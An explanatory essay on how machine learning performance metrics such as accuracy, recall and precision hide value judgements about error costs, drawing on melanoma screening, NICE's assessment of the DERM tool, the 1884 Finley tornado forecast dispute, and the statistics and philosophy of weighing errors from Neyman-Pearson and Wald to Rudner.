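# How performance metrics turn social requirements into numbers in machine learning, and where value judgements hide

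## From a requirement to a score: the basic ideas

Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program, called a model, makes predictions about new cases, such as whether a mole is cancerous, whether a borrower will default, or which documents answer a search. A performance metric is a formula that turns a model's results on a set of test cases into a number. Engineers use the number to compare models, and sometimes to decide whether any is fit for use.

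A performance metric starts from a requirement, a statement in words of what people want or are owed from the system. For example, a hospital might want a tool that finds sick patients without alarming healthy ones. Nobody can rank two models by that statement alone, so someone chooses a formula to represent it. *Pairing Conceptual Modeling with Machine Learning* (Maass and Storey, 2021) describes metrics as "operationalizations of quality requirements". Choosing the formula requires value judgements, which are decisions about what is better, worse or acceptable that the data alone cannot settle. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls these judgements inevitable whenever an abstract concept becomes a measurable quantity.

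They are also easy to overlook, partly because the people who know what they need often can't read the formula. One data scientist interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) insisted that a successful project must specify its evaluation metric as a requirement, but also said that customers "don't understand the performance measures".

### Four outcomes and the ratios built from them

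In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 20 have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. This proportion is realistic. *Skin cancer screening participation and impact on melanoma incidence in Germany* reports that a screening project in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein found 585 melanomas among 360,288 people, or about 16 per 10,000. A model checks everyone's skin and flags some of them, which sorts people into four groups. True positives are people with melanoma whom the model flags, and false positives are healthy people it flags. False negatives are people with melanoma whom the model doesn't flag, and true negatives are healthy people it doesn't flag. The table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

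Now compare two models. Model A flags nobody. Model B finds 18 of the 20 melanomas and wrongly flags 500 healthy people.

| | How to compute it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | count | 0 | 18 |
| False negatives (FN) | count | 20 | 2 |
| False positives (FP) | count | 0 | 500 |
| True negatives (TN) | count | 9,980 | 9,480 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 99.8% | 94.98% |
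| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 3.5% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0% | 5.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people the model flags. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, which is the share of healthy people the model does not flag.

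Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive, which is a property of the population and not of the model. Here it is 0.2%. If model B were used in a clinic where one person in ten has melanoma, with the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would rise from 3.5% to about 67%.

By accuracy, model A wins by almost five points, although a blank sheet of paper would do the same job. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, open with this trap, and it is an old one. What makes it more than a curiosity is the arithmetic underneath. Suppose a missed melanoma is as bad as $k$ false alarms. This $k$ is the cost ratio. Model A then costs $20k$ and model B costs $2k + 500$, so B is the better model when

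$$2k + 500 < 20k, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad k > \frac{500}{18} \approx 27.8.$$

Someone who thinks a missed melanoma is as bad as thirty needless appointments should choose B, and someone who thinks it is as bad as twenty should choose A. They agree on every figure in the table, so further testing of the models would not settle their disagreement. Accuracy counts every error equally, 20 for A and 502 for B, so anyone who ranks the models by accuracy has set $k$ at 1, very likely without noticing. Whether model B's low precision counts against it also depends on $k$, because that precision reflects the same 18 correct flags and 500 false ones that give the break-even point of 27.8.

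A and B might be the same model with different decision thresholds. Most models produce a score, such as an estimated probability of cancer, and people act on it only when it passes the threshold. If the threshold is above every score, the model flags nobody, and at a lower threshold it flags 518 people. An engineer who chose between these two thresholds by accuracy would pick the one that flags nobody. A rule from twentieth-century statistics gives the right threshold for a given cost ratio.

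*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to weigh the two kinds of error. Let a false positive have weight $c$ and a false negative weight $1 - c$, and let $R$ be the average weighted error per case. Accuracy equals $1 - 2R$ with $c$ fixed at one half, so it treats the two errors as equally bad. The paper applies this to prostate cancer, where a missed case may mean death and needless treatment may mean erectile dysfunction. Treatment harms the sick as well as the healthy, so the harm of missing a case is the harm of death minus that of the treatment that would have prevented it. The two errors are therefore equally bad only if erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death. Using accuracy assumes this, though few patients or doctors would agree with it.

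Flores and colleagues used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three research conferences held in 2024. At two of them, the general machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, accuracy was the most common metric for yes/no predictions, appearing in more than half of the papers. Accuracy suits some tasks. If a program reads printed letters, all 26 are about equally common, and mistaking an O for a Q does no more harm than the reverse, then counting errors is a good way to score it. Accuracy becomes a problem when people use it out of habit for tasks where some categories are more common than others and some errors do more harm.

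The word "accuracy" can itself be misleading. The "99.8% accuracy" with which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin comes from an Associated Press news item, *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025), about a British system named DERM. The full headline refers to accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which is different from overall accuracy. Health Tech World's *AI shown to outperform human experts for skin cancer detection* (2024) gives the same 99.8% as a negative predictive value, the share of people cleared by the system who really were free of cancer. Dermatologists scored 98.9% on the same measure.

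Negative predictive value can also be misleading, since model A scores 99.8% on it by clearing everybody. DERM sorts patients whom a family doctor has already referred urgently, and about 6% of them turn out to have skin cancer. Clearing everybody in that group would score 94%, so DERM's 99.8% is a real achievement there if it covers all skin cancers. In the general population, the same score would be no better than model A's.

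### Five choices between the requirement and the score

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues count four value-laden choices in an evaluation: picking metrics, balancing several of them, choosing test data and deciding what level is acceptable. If we divide these choices slightly differently and add one that comes before any formula, we get five.

1. Somebody decides what recorded outcome stands for the goal, such as a biopsy result for "has cancer".
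2. Somebody decides how heavily each kind of error weighs.
3. Somebody decides how to add up results over cases and people, and so whose results disappear into whose average.
4. Somebody decides which test data to use, and with them which patients, cameras and clinics count as typical.
5. Somebody decides what score is enough, which is the acceptance level.

The choice of outcome is the easiest to miss because it is made before any calculation. People usually care about a construct, something they cannot observe directly, such as health or satisfaction, so they measure a proxy instead. The textbook chapter *Setting and Measuring Goals* gives an example where the two diverge. A marketing firm sells law practices a chatbot that answers simple legal questions and passes the rest on to a lawyer. Improving the language model raises its score because the chatbot answers more questions correctly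 by itself. This pleases the public, but the lawyers, who pay for the chatbot to find clients, get fewer of them.

The way results are combined can change a model's score. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell seven types of forest apart in a data set of 581,012 records. Their metric was F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. Pooling all records gave an F1 of 0.8916. Computing F1 for each forest type and averaging the seven results gave 0.8425 from the same predictions, because the model did worse on the rare types. Pooling gives each record equal weight, while averaging gives each type equal weight, so the choice between them is political when the classes are groups of people.

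All five choices appear in the assessment of DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), from England's health technology adviser, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent queue; otherwise a dermatologist looks at the images.

The label used for "cancer" was not always reliable. In one study, a single dermatologist decided the true answer for every lesion that had not been biopsied, and the committee worried about bias. The committee noted that the tool is meant to identify harmless lesions and so free up dermatologists, but it considered catching cancers just as important. In data from clinics already using DERM, its sensitivity was 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. Its specificity was far less certain, with figures ranging from 42% to 73%.

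Those averages came almost entirely from white patients. One study had no participants with black skin, and in another they made up 1%. The studies also excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions, for example because hair covered the spot or because it was on the palm or under a nail. NICE therefore considered people with black or brown skin separately and asked for a health professional to review every case in that group.

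The committee did not specify what sensitivity would be good enough. It compared DERM with doctors instead. In one study, DERM's sensitivity was 96.0%, against 93.8% for face-to-face examination. In another, it was 94.0%, against 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. The margins of error overlapped, and the committee concluded that it had no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. That is a modest standard, since neither study had tested whether DERM and the doctors were equivalent. NICE allowed the tool for three years on condition that the company gather more evidence. The committee's lay members said they would rather have a face-to-face examination.

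Accuracy would have been a misleading way to judge DERM. With 6% of referrals cancerous, a system that cleared everybody would be 94% accurate while missing every cancer. DERM, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 42%, would be about 45% accurate.

### Comparing learning methods, or judging fitness for one use

Accuracy is a poor guide to a skin cancer tool, yet it is popular among researchers. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) offers the charitable explanation that researchers are usually asking a different question. A learner-centred evaluation tests whether a new algorithm learns better than an old one, and treats the model only as evidence about the algorithm. An application-centred evaluation assesses what will happen when a particular model is used among particular people and machines. The paper compares asking whether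 a model is good to asking whether a glass is good, which depends on whether the glass is for a toddler or for serving wine to the boss.

When researchers compare learning methods, it makes sense to hold everything else constant. They share a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a metric, and see whose method scores highest. A crude metric does limited damage in these comparisons if it is equally crude for everyone, though it can still rank the wrong model first, as models A and B show. Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences on language and image processing and found this style of evaluation in nearly all of them. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used test data drawn from the same source as the training data, and only 26 reported any margin of error. They found no fairness analyses.

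The damage comes when a developer takes a score made for comparing algorithms and reads it as a verdict on a product. Hutchinson and colleagues set out the six assumptions that this reading needs, each of which narrows the question further:

- Only consequences count, so it no longer matters whether the people in the training data consented.
- The model's surroundings shrink to a list of inputs and right answers.
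- Once the model has made its prediction, the evaluator ignores the input, and with it any chance of seeing on whom the errors fall.
- Each effect on a person becomes a number, and the numbers can be averaged across people.
- All failures are equally bad.
- The test data resemble the world.

Someone who accepts all six assumptions can replace the question "will this model serve well here?" with "what share of the test cases did it get right?" Few people would defend all six, but the more careful evaluations tend to drop only one or two. Some fairness studies, for instance, break results down by group and separate the kinds of error, but still take the test data and the averaging for granted.

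The two purposes also call for different readings of the same figure. Maass and Storey observe that people use relative scores to compare models and absolute scores to decide whether a model is good enough. To decide whether to install model B, a hospital needs an acceptance level as well as evidence that B beats A. Maass and Storey want this level fixed before training begins, so that the results cannot influence it. They concede that businesses often don't follow this order, and that promising results themselves persuade managers to carry on. Legislators ask the application-centred question too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems.

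### A limit to respect, or a quantity to maximise

An acceptance level treats a requirement as a limit. A ranking treats it as a quantity of which more is always better. The difference is older than machine learning, and Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, connect it with a familiar division in ethics. Norms, such as duties and prohibitions, are conditions to fulfil: conduct either complies or it does not. Values are goods to pursue, and conduct can promote them to a greater or lesser degree. In computing terms a norm is a constraint and a value is an objective, and the two fit together in one formula:

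$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; v(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in AR.$$

Here $AR$ is the acceptable region, the set of actions that break no norm, and $v$ measures how much good an action does. Sileno and Zurek let both depend on the situation as well. One picks the allowed action with the highest $v$. Safety engineers already write requirements partly in this way. In aviation, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a performance requirement for a learned component specifies a metric and its admissible values.

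Treating a requirement as a limit or as a quantity can change which model wins. Suppose a third melanoma detector, model C, finds 17 of the 20 melanomas, one fewer than B, but wrongly flags only 100 people where B flags 500. If the hospital sets a limit, requiring models to find at least 90% of melanomas, and picks the qualifying model with the fewest false alarms, model C is ruled out because its recall is 85%. Suppose instead that the hospital minimises a weighted total of errors, counting each missed melanoma as 50 false alarms. Model C's total is 3 × 50 + 100 = 250 and model B's is 2 × 50 + 500 = 600, so C wins. C beats B as long as a missed melanoma counts as fewer than 400 false alarms.

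Sileno and Zurek point out that either form can be rewritten as the other. One can turn a constraint into an objective by minimising the number of violations, or an objective into a constraint by forbidding anything below a minimum. They call the rewriting of objectives as norms "lossy", and the melanoma case shows losses in both directions. Under the limit, a model that finds all 20 melanomas is rated no higher than one that finds 18. Under the total, 400 fewer false alarms can offset one more missed cancer. That may be sensible for a health service with too few dermatologists, but it changes the requirement if the requirement was something owed to each patient.

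Limits also involve value judgements. Someone has to justify choosing 90% rather than 85%, and between models B and C that choice implies that detecting one more melanoma is worth at least 400 false alarms, whether or not anyone worked this out. Sileno and Zurek add that a limit may exclude high-value options, so limits need checking against what they were meant to protect. Limits can also conflict with each other. A hospital that requires a recall of at least 95% and a false positive rate of at most 1% may find that no available model meets both. The acceptable region is then empty, which Sileno and Zurek class as an unresolved conflict of norms. To decide which limit to relax, the hospital still has to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

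## The 1884 dispute over tornado forecasts

Weather forecasters argued about how to score yes/no predictions long before machine learning existed. In the spring of 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army's Signal Corps, issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Twice a day he stated whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He published the results in July, and within six months three critics had proposed other ways to score them.

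Finley treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools his figures into a table that Finley himself never drew:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 (misses) | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

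Finley's "percentage of verification" was what machine learning now calls accuracy. He was right in 2,708 (28 + 2,680) of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6% of the time.

In August someone signing as "G." wrote to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert calculated from Finley's own data that someone who predicted "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was Gilbert, though nobody has shown it.

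Finley's accuracy was lower than the ignoramus's because of his 100 tornado warnings. A "no tornado" forecast would have been right in 72 of those cases. He could have raised his accuracy even by discarding warnings at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines him tossing a coin for each warning and keeping the warning only on heads. That would leave about 14 hits and 37 false alarms, and raise his accuracy to 97.4%.

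Finley's way of counting has some merit. He had written in June that one aim of the Army's tornado work was to allay needless fear in the regions most often hit, and a correct "no tornado" forecast serves that aim. He also held that forecasting conditions unfavourable to tornadoes required careful study. Hazen developed this point in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887). Tornadoes are likely on perhaps 50 days a year, and it takes knowledge to tell which districts will escape on such a day. Some of the 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts were therefore difficult to make, but accuracy counts them the same as those for days when nobody expected a tornado.

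### Gilbert's two ratios

Gilbert's first measure leaves out the 2,680 quiet cases altogether. It takes the occasions when a tornado was forecast, observed or both, and asks on what share of them forecast and tornado coincided:

$$v = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}} = \frac{28}{28 + 72 + 23} = 0.228.$$

The measure reflects the requirement that a forecaster should find tornadoes, with no credit for noticing their absence, so an ignoramus who always forecasts "no tornado" scores zero. Gilbert was dissatisfied because a forecaster of the same skill would score higher on a common event than on a rare one. If "no tornado" is the event to be found, the score from Finley's table is 2,680 / (2,680 + 72 + 23), or 0.966.

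His second measure gives credit only for beating chance. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so if Finley had scattered his 100 warnings blindly, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803 hits, or about 1.8. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits from the top and bottom of the first ratio:

$$\frac{28 - 1.8}{123 - 1.8} = 0.216.$$

This ratio is zero for random guesses, and it is the same whether the event is "tornado" or "no tornado". It also shows that Finley had some skill, since he had about 15 times as many hits as expected by chance.

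How much skill Finley showed depends on how chance is defined. Gilbert's random forecaster spreads warnings evenly over the spring. Someone who could merely recognise a stormy day would probably get more than 1.8 hits from 100 warnings, and Finley would look less impressive by comparison. Henry Clayton, a meteorologist who took up the subject in 1889, wanted to calculate chance from the weather of past years instead. Murphy agrees that Gilbert's method underestimates skill, because it gives a forecaster no credit for foreseeing that a season will be unusual.

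### Peirce's two witnesses

In November the logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a short note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that two witnesses had produced the forecasts between them. An infallible witness answers a share $i$ of the questions. An ignorant one answers the rest, saying "tornado" at random in a share $j$ of cases. Their recall, which forecasters call the hit rate, and their false positive rate, or false alarm rate, are then

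$$\frac{28}{51} = i + (1 - i)\,j, \qquad \frac{72}{2752} = (1 - i)\,j.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the ignorant witness and leaves

$$i = \frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2752} = 0.549 - 0.026 = 0.523.$$

So Finley's results are what one would expect if the infallible witness had answered 52% of the questions and the ignorant one had answered the rest, saying "tornado" about one time in 18. The requirement is that warnings separate tornado cases from quiet ones.

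Peirce's measure weights misses more heavily than false alarms, although he derived it without mentioning the harm either one causes. Each miss lowers the score by 1/51 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so one miss counts as much as 54 false alarms. This ratio depends on how common tornadoes were that spring. If they had been twice as common, it would have been about 26, though each tornado would have done just as much damage.

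Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, consider this weighting a strength of Peirce's measure. They compare two sets of forecasts with the same accuracy, 98.8%. One has five false alarms and one miss, and the other has one false alarm and five misses. Peirce's measure gives the first 0.823 and the second 0.498, which is surely the right order for a deadly event. Ebert and Milne concede that the same feature would be a liability if the deadly event were common, since misses would then count for less than false alarms. Tornadoes are rare, so the measure rightly gives more weight to misses, but how much more is not based on the damage tornadoes cause.

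### Doolittle's double requirement

Peirce's measure also penalizes false alarms very little when the event is rare. If Finley had issued 72 more false alarms, his score would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497, though only about one in six of his warnings would have come true. The mathematician Myrick Doolittle, who presented his own measure in Washington that December, thought Peirce paid too little attention to whether warnings were fulfilled.

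Doolittle wanted both things at once: tornadoes should be forecast, and forecasts of tornadoes should come true. Finley had forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, and 28 of his 100 warnings had come true. Doolittle multiplied the two shares after subtracting the 1.8 lucky hits throughout:

$$\frac{28 - 1.8}{51 - 1.8} \times \frac{28 - 1.8}{100 - 1.8} = 0.532 \times 0.267 = 0.142.$$

With 72 more false alarms, this score would have fallen by nearly half, to 0.077. But it also gives a perfect 1 to a forecaster who is always wrong, because the formula is equivalent to squaring a correlation, which removes the minus sign.

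Another critic, Henry Farquhar, objected that Doolittle had mixed two different tests. Doolittle's result equals Peirce's measure multiplied by a second one, which compares how often tornadoes followed each kind of forecast. Doolittle explained the difference by saying that Peirce had imagined an infallible prophet, who makes the forecasts fit the weather, whereas to get the second measure one would imagine a powerful Djinn, who makes the weather fit the forecasts.

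Ebert and Milne side with Farquhar. They argue that a forecaster's job is to match the weather, so the weather must be the standard, and a shortage of tornadoes is a poor excuse for a low score. This is convincing as a way to grade forecasters, but less so for a family deciding whether to go down to the cellar. The family knows the forecast but not the weather, so they need to know the share of warnings that come true, which was 28%.

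### What a warning is worth

Peirce's note also contained a formula for average profit per forecast. Let $p$ be the profit from a correctly forecast tornado, meaning what the warning saves, and $l$ the loss from a false alarm. As *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* gives it, the formula is

$$B = \frac{p \cdot \text{hits} - l \cdot \text{false alarms}}{\text{all forecasts}} = \frac{28p - 72l}{2803}.$$

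Dividing the profit by $p$ gives net benefit, a measure now used in medicine. On Finley's table the profit is positive only if $p/l$ is greater than 72/28, or about 2.6. His warnings were therefore worth having if the benefit of one hit was more than about 2.6 times the loss from one false alarm. Misses don't appear in the formula because it compares Finley's warnings with no warnings, and a family hit by a tornado he missed was no worse off than it would have been without him.

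The ratio $p/l$ is the cost ratio again, since a miss loses what a hit would have saved. Accuracy sets it at 1, which treats the benefit of a correct tornado warning as equal to the loss from a false alarm. With $p$ and $l$ both set to 1, the formula gives (28 − 72) / 2,803, or −1.6%, which is the gap between Finley's accuracy and the ignoramus's.

Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth. In 1890 Nichols extended the idea, arguing that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction might justify a tornado warning. Neither formula supplies the values of $p$ and $l$, and the people who gain from a warning may not be the ones who lose by it. George Curtis, who examined Finley's later forecasts in 1887, worried that a warning covering a larger area might include more tornadoes but be less useful if it alarmed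 many more people for each person it helped.

### Which forecaster is better?

Finley's forecasts had now received scores of 0.966, 0.228, 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142. Different scores alone do not prove that the critics disagreed, since the measures may simply use different scales, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The critics disagreed if their measures would rank forecasters differently. Suppose a colleague who warned more readily than Finley had issued 600 warnings in the same spring, with 45 hits and 555 false alarms, and so missed only six tornadoes.

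| Measure | What it requires | Finley | Anxious colleague | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be right as often as possible | 0.966 | 0.800 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert's first ratio | Find tornadoes, with no credit for quiet cases | 0.228 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Gilbert's second ratio | The same, but beat chance | 0.216 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Peirce's measure | Separate tornado cases from quiet ones | 0.523 | 0.681 | 0 |
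| Doolittle's measure | Forecast the tornadoes, and have warnings come true | 0.142 | 0.049 | undefined |
| Peirce's profit | Save more than the false alarms cost | positive if $p/l$ > 2.6 | positive if $p/l$ > 12.3 | 0 |

Peirce's measure ranks the colleague first, Gilbert's and Doolittle's rank Finley first, and accuracy ranks first a forecaster who never warns anyone. The rankings differ because the measures are based on different ideas of success. The colleague's 17 extra hits come with 483 extra false alarms, so by the profit formula the colleague is better than Finley when one hit is worth more than about 28 false alarms. Peirce's measure favours the colleague because it counts one hit as equal to 54 false alarms. Nobody in 1884 had asked people on the Great Plains whether a hit was worth more than 28 false alarms to them, which would depend on how they weighed lives against trips to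 the cellar and lost working days.

### What counts as a hit

All these scores are calculated from the same four counts, which depend on choices. Finley forecast conditions favourable to tornadoes, but he counted a warning as fulfilled only if a funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during the forecast period. He relied on more than 800 reporting stations, which he admitted were too few to cover the territory.

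Hazen complained that a tornado five miles outside the forecast district counted twice against the forecaster, once as a false alarm and once as a miss. By his count, Finley's forecasts for June 1885 included 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, which is 15% by Gilbert's first ratio. Hazen then gave partial credit for tornadoes in neighbouring districts, included some other destructive storms, and arrived at 49%. He called his weights a working hypothesis. They make sense for judging whether Finley understood the atmosphere, but less sense for judging whether he protected anybody, because people five miles outside the district had received no warning.

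### More than two kinds of weather

Gilbert's ratios apply only to yes/no questions. Peirce wrote that he had a solution for three or more alternatives, which required assigning relative values to the different kinds of mistake, but he left it out of his note. Doolittle doubted that anyone could find one, writing that "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution of such a problem".

The difficulty grows quickly with the number of outcomes. With two outcomes there are two kinds of error, and somebody has to settle one ratio, the seriousness of one error relative to the other. With fair weather, rain and snow there are six kinds of error and five such ratios to settle. Clayton accepted in 1891 that each kind of weather should count in proportion to its importance, "even though the weighting be somewhat arbitrary". Murphy reports that later attempts all needed simplifying assumptions,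 restrictive conditions or arbitrary weights, and that specialists now accept that no measure is universally acceptable.

The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen was sceptical of scoring forecasts with a single number, even when there were only two possible outcomes. In 1893 he compared the search for such a number to valuing a person or a nation by one. He preferred to show what weather had followed each forecast. For Finley, a tornado followed 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of the "no tornado" ones. Readers can interpret those two percentages using their own view of how much worse a missed tornado is than a false alarm, but they have to settle on such a view before they can use the percentages to rank several forecasters.

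### Old formulas under new names

Most later researchers did not know about the dispute and reinvented its formulas. Meteorologists rediscovered Gilbert's first ratio in 1949 as the threat score and in the 1970s as the critical success index. Beh notes that ecologists and biologists had also found it independently. Peirce's measure became Youden's index in medicine in 1950 and the true skill statistic in meteorology in 1987. Doolittle's measure is the same as the mean square contingency that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1904.

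In 1888 Doolittle corrected Finley's accuracy for chance, which gave 0.355. Forecasters still widely use his formula, which they call the Heidke skill score after a 1926 paper. Doolittle had worked it out in order to criticise it. This origin surprised even Murphy, an expert on forecast scoring. Doolittle thought it a mistake to average the success of forecasts as different as "tornado" and "no tornado", and wrote that removing chance from the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

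## Weighing errors: statistics and philosophy, 1930s to 1960s

Peirce's profit formula left two numbers for someone to supply, the value of a hit and the cost of a false alarm. Between 1933 and 1950, statisticians worked out what follows once someone chooses such numbers. Philosophers then disagreed about whether choosing them is part of a scientist's job, and some of their successors have extended the argument to machine learning.

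### Two kinds of error

If several stars appear close together in the sky, one could calculate how often chance would produce such a grouping and, if it is very rare, conclude that the stars form a system. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand doubted that any test of this kind was reliable. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, agreed that no such test could by itself show whether one particular hypothesis was true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. One such rule is to measure some quantity, reject the hypothesis if the quantity exceeds a fixed value, and otherwise accept the hypothesis.

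Anyone who follows such a rule can reject a true hypothesis, which statisticians now call an error of the first kind, or accept a false one, an error of the second kind. If the hypothesis is "this patient is healthy", the first is a false positive and the second a false negative. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between them to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. Requiring more votes protects the innocent but also frees more of the guilty. They wrote that which error is worse depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are, and what people currently think about punishment. Mathematics could show how to control and minimise the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

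Their method sets a ceiling on errors of the first kind, then seeks the test with the fewest errors of the second kind. When there is one definite alternative to the hypothesis, that test is the likelihood-ratio test, a result now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Neyman-Pearson lemma*). In medical terms, the likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability in a sick patient divided by its probability in a healthy one. The test flags the results with the highest ratios first and continues down the list until it reaches the permitted false positive rate. No other rule with the same false positive rate finds more of the sick, because this one flags the results that add the most detections per false positive. The lemma gives the order in which to flag patients, but someone still has to choose the permitted false positive rate.

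Many researchers set the ceiling at 5% by convention, but the same ceiling can imply very different weightings of the two errors. Model B, the earlier melanoma detector, has a false positive rate of 5.0%. In the general population, its break-even cost ratio was about 27.8. In the clinic where one person in ten has melanoma, it would find 900 cases per 10,000 people and raise about 451 false alarms, so it would be worth using even if a missed melanoma were only slightly more than half as bad as a false alarm.

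### Wald's losses

The statistician Abraham Wald made the balance explicit in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which Jeffrey summarises in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). In Wald's method, the investigator first assigns a loss to each way of being wrong. The risk of a rule is its average loss, calculated separately for each possible state of the world. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed melanoma a loss of 30, three ways of screening compare as follows.

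| Rule | Risk if the person has melanoma | Risk if the person is healthy | Average loss when 0.2% have melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 30 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Use model B | 3 | 0.05 | 0.056 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 1 | 0.998 |

If the base rate is known, one can use it to average each rule's two risks and choose the rule with the lowest average, which here is model B by a narrow margin. Wald thought that investigators often don't know the base rate, and for those cases he proposed the minimax criterion, which selects the rule whose worst risk is smallest. The worst risks here are 30, 3 and 1, so the minimax choice is to send all 10,000 people to a dermatologist.

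Jeffrey called minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because it amounts to playing against a malevolent Nature that picks the least favourable base rate. Wald conceded that Nature does not do this on purpose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did when the base rate is unknown. Jeffrey accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but complained that nobody had explained when. So two people who agree on every loss can still choose different rules if one is more cautious about an unknown base rate.

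### The threshold rule

When a probability is available for each patient, the losses lead directly to a decision threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has melanoma, given the evidence. Let a false positive cost $c$ and a false negative $1 - c$, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the patient is a mistake with probability $1 - p$, and not flagging is a mistake with probability $p$, so the expected costs are

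$$\text{flag: } (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{do not flag: } p\,(1-c).$$

Flagging is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c < p\,(1-c), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > c,$$

because the term $pc$ appears on both sides and cancels. The threshold is simply the cost of a false positive on this scale. If a missed case is worth $k$ false alarms, then $k = (1-c)/c$, and

$$c = \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so $k = 1$ and the threshold is 50%. With $k = 27.8$ the threshold is about 3.5%, so a doctor who accepts that ratio should refer a patient who has a 96% chance of being healthy.

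3.5% is also model B's precision, because flagging a whole group breaks even when its average probability equals the threshold. If the model gave each flagged person a separate probability, the clinic could do better by referring only those above the threshold.

The rule also explains what Peirce's 1884 measure rewards. On Finley's figures, a missed tornado counted as much as 54 false alarms, which gives a threshold of 1/55, or 1.8%. Tornadoes occurred in the same share of all cases. A forecaster who wanted the highest score would therefore issue a warning whenever a tornado was more likely than usual.

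The formula also works when correct decisions have drawbacks, as in the prostate cancer example, because, as Jeffrey noted, a choice between two actions requires only differences in value. Then $k$ is how much better it is to refer a sick patient than not to, divided by how much worse it is to refer a healthy one than not to. The formula assumes that the probabilities are right, meaning that about 3.5% of the patients given a probability of 3.5% have melanoma.

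### The argument from inductive risk

Neyman and Pearson left the balance of errors to "the investigator", who is usually a scientist. Many philosophers of the time held that science itself should be free of ethical judgements. They could accept that a scientist makes a value judgement in choosing to study cancer, because that choice comes before the research. The philosopher C. West Churchman argued in 1948 that values also enter at the end of an inquiry, and Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form:

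1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

In Rudner's factory examples, we need to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

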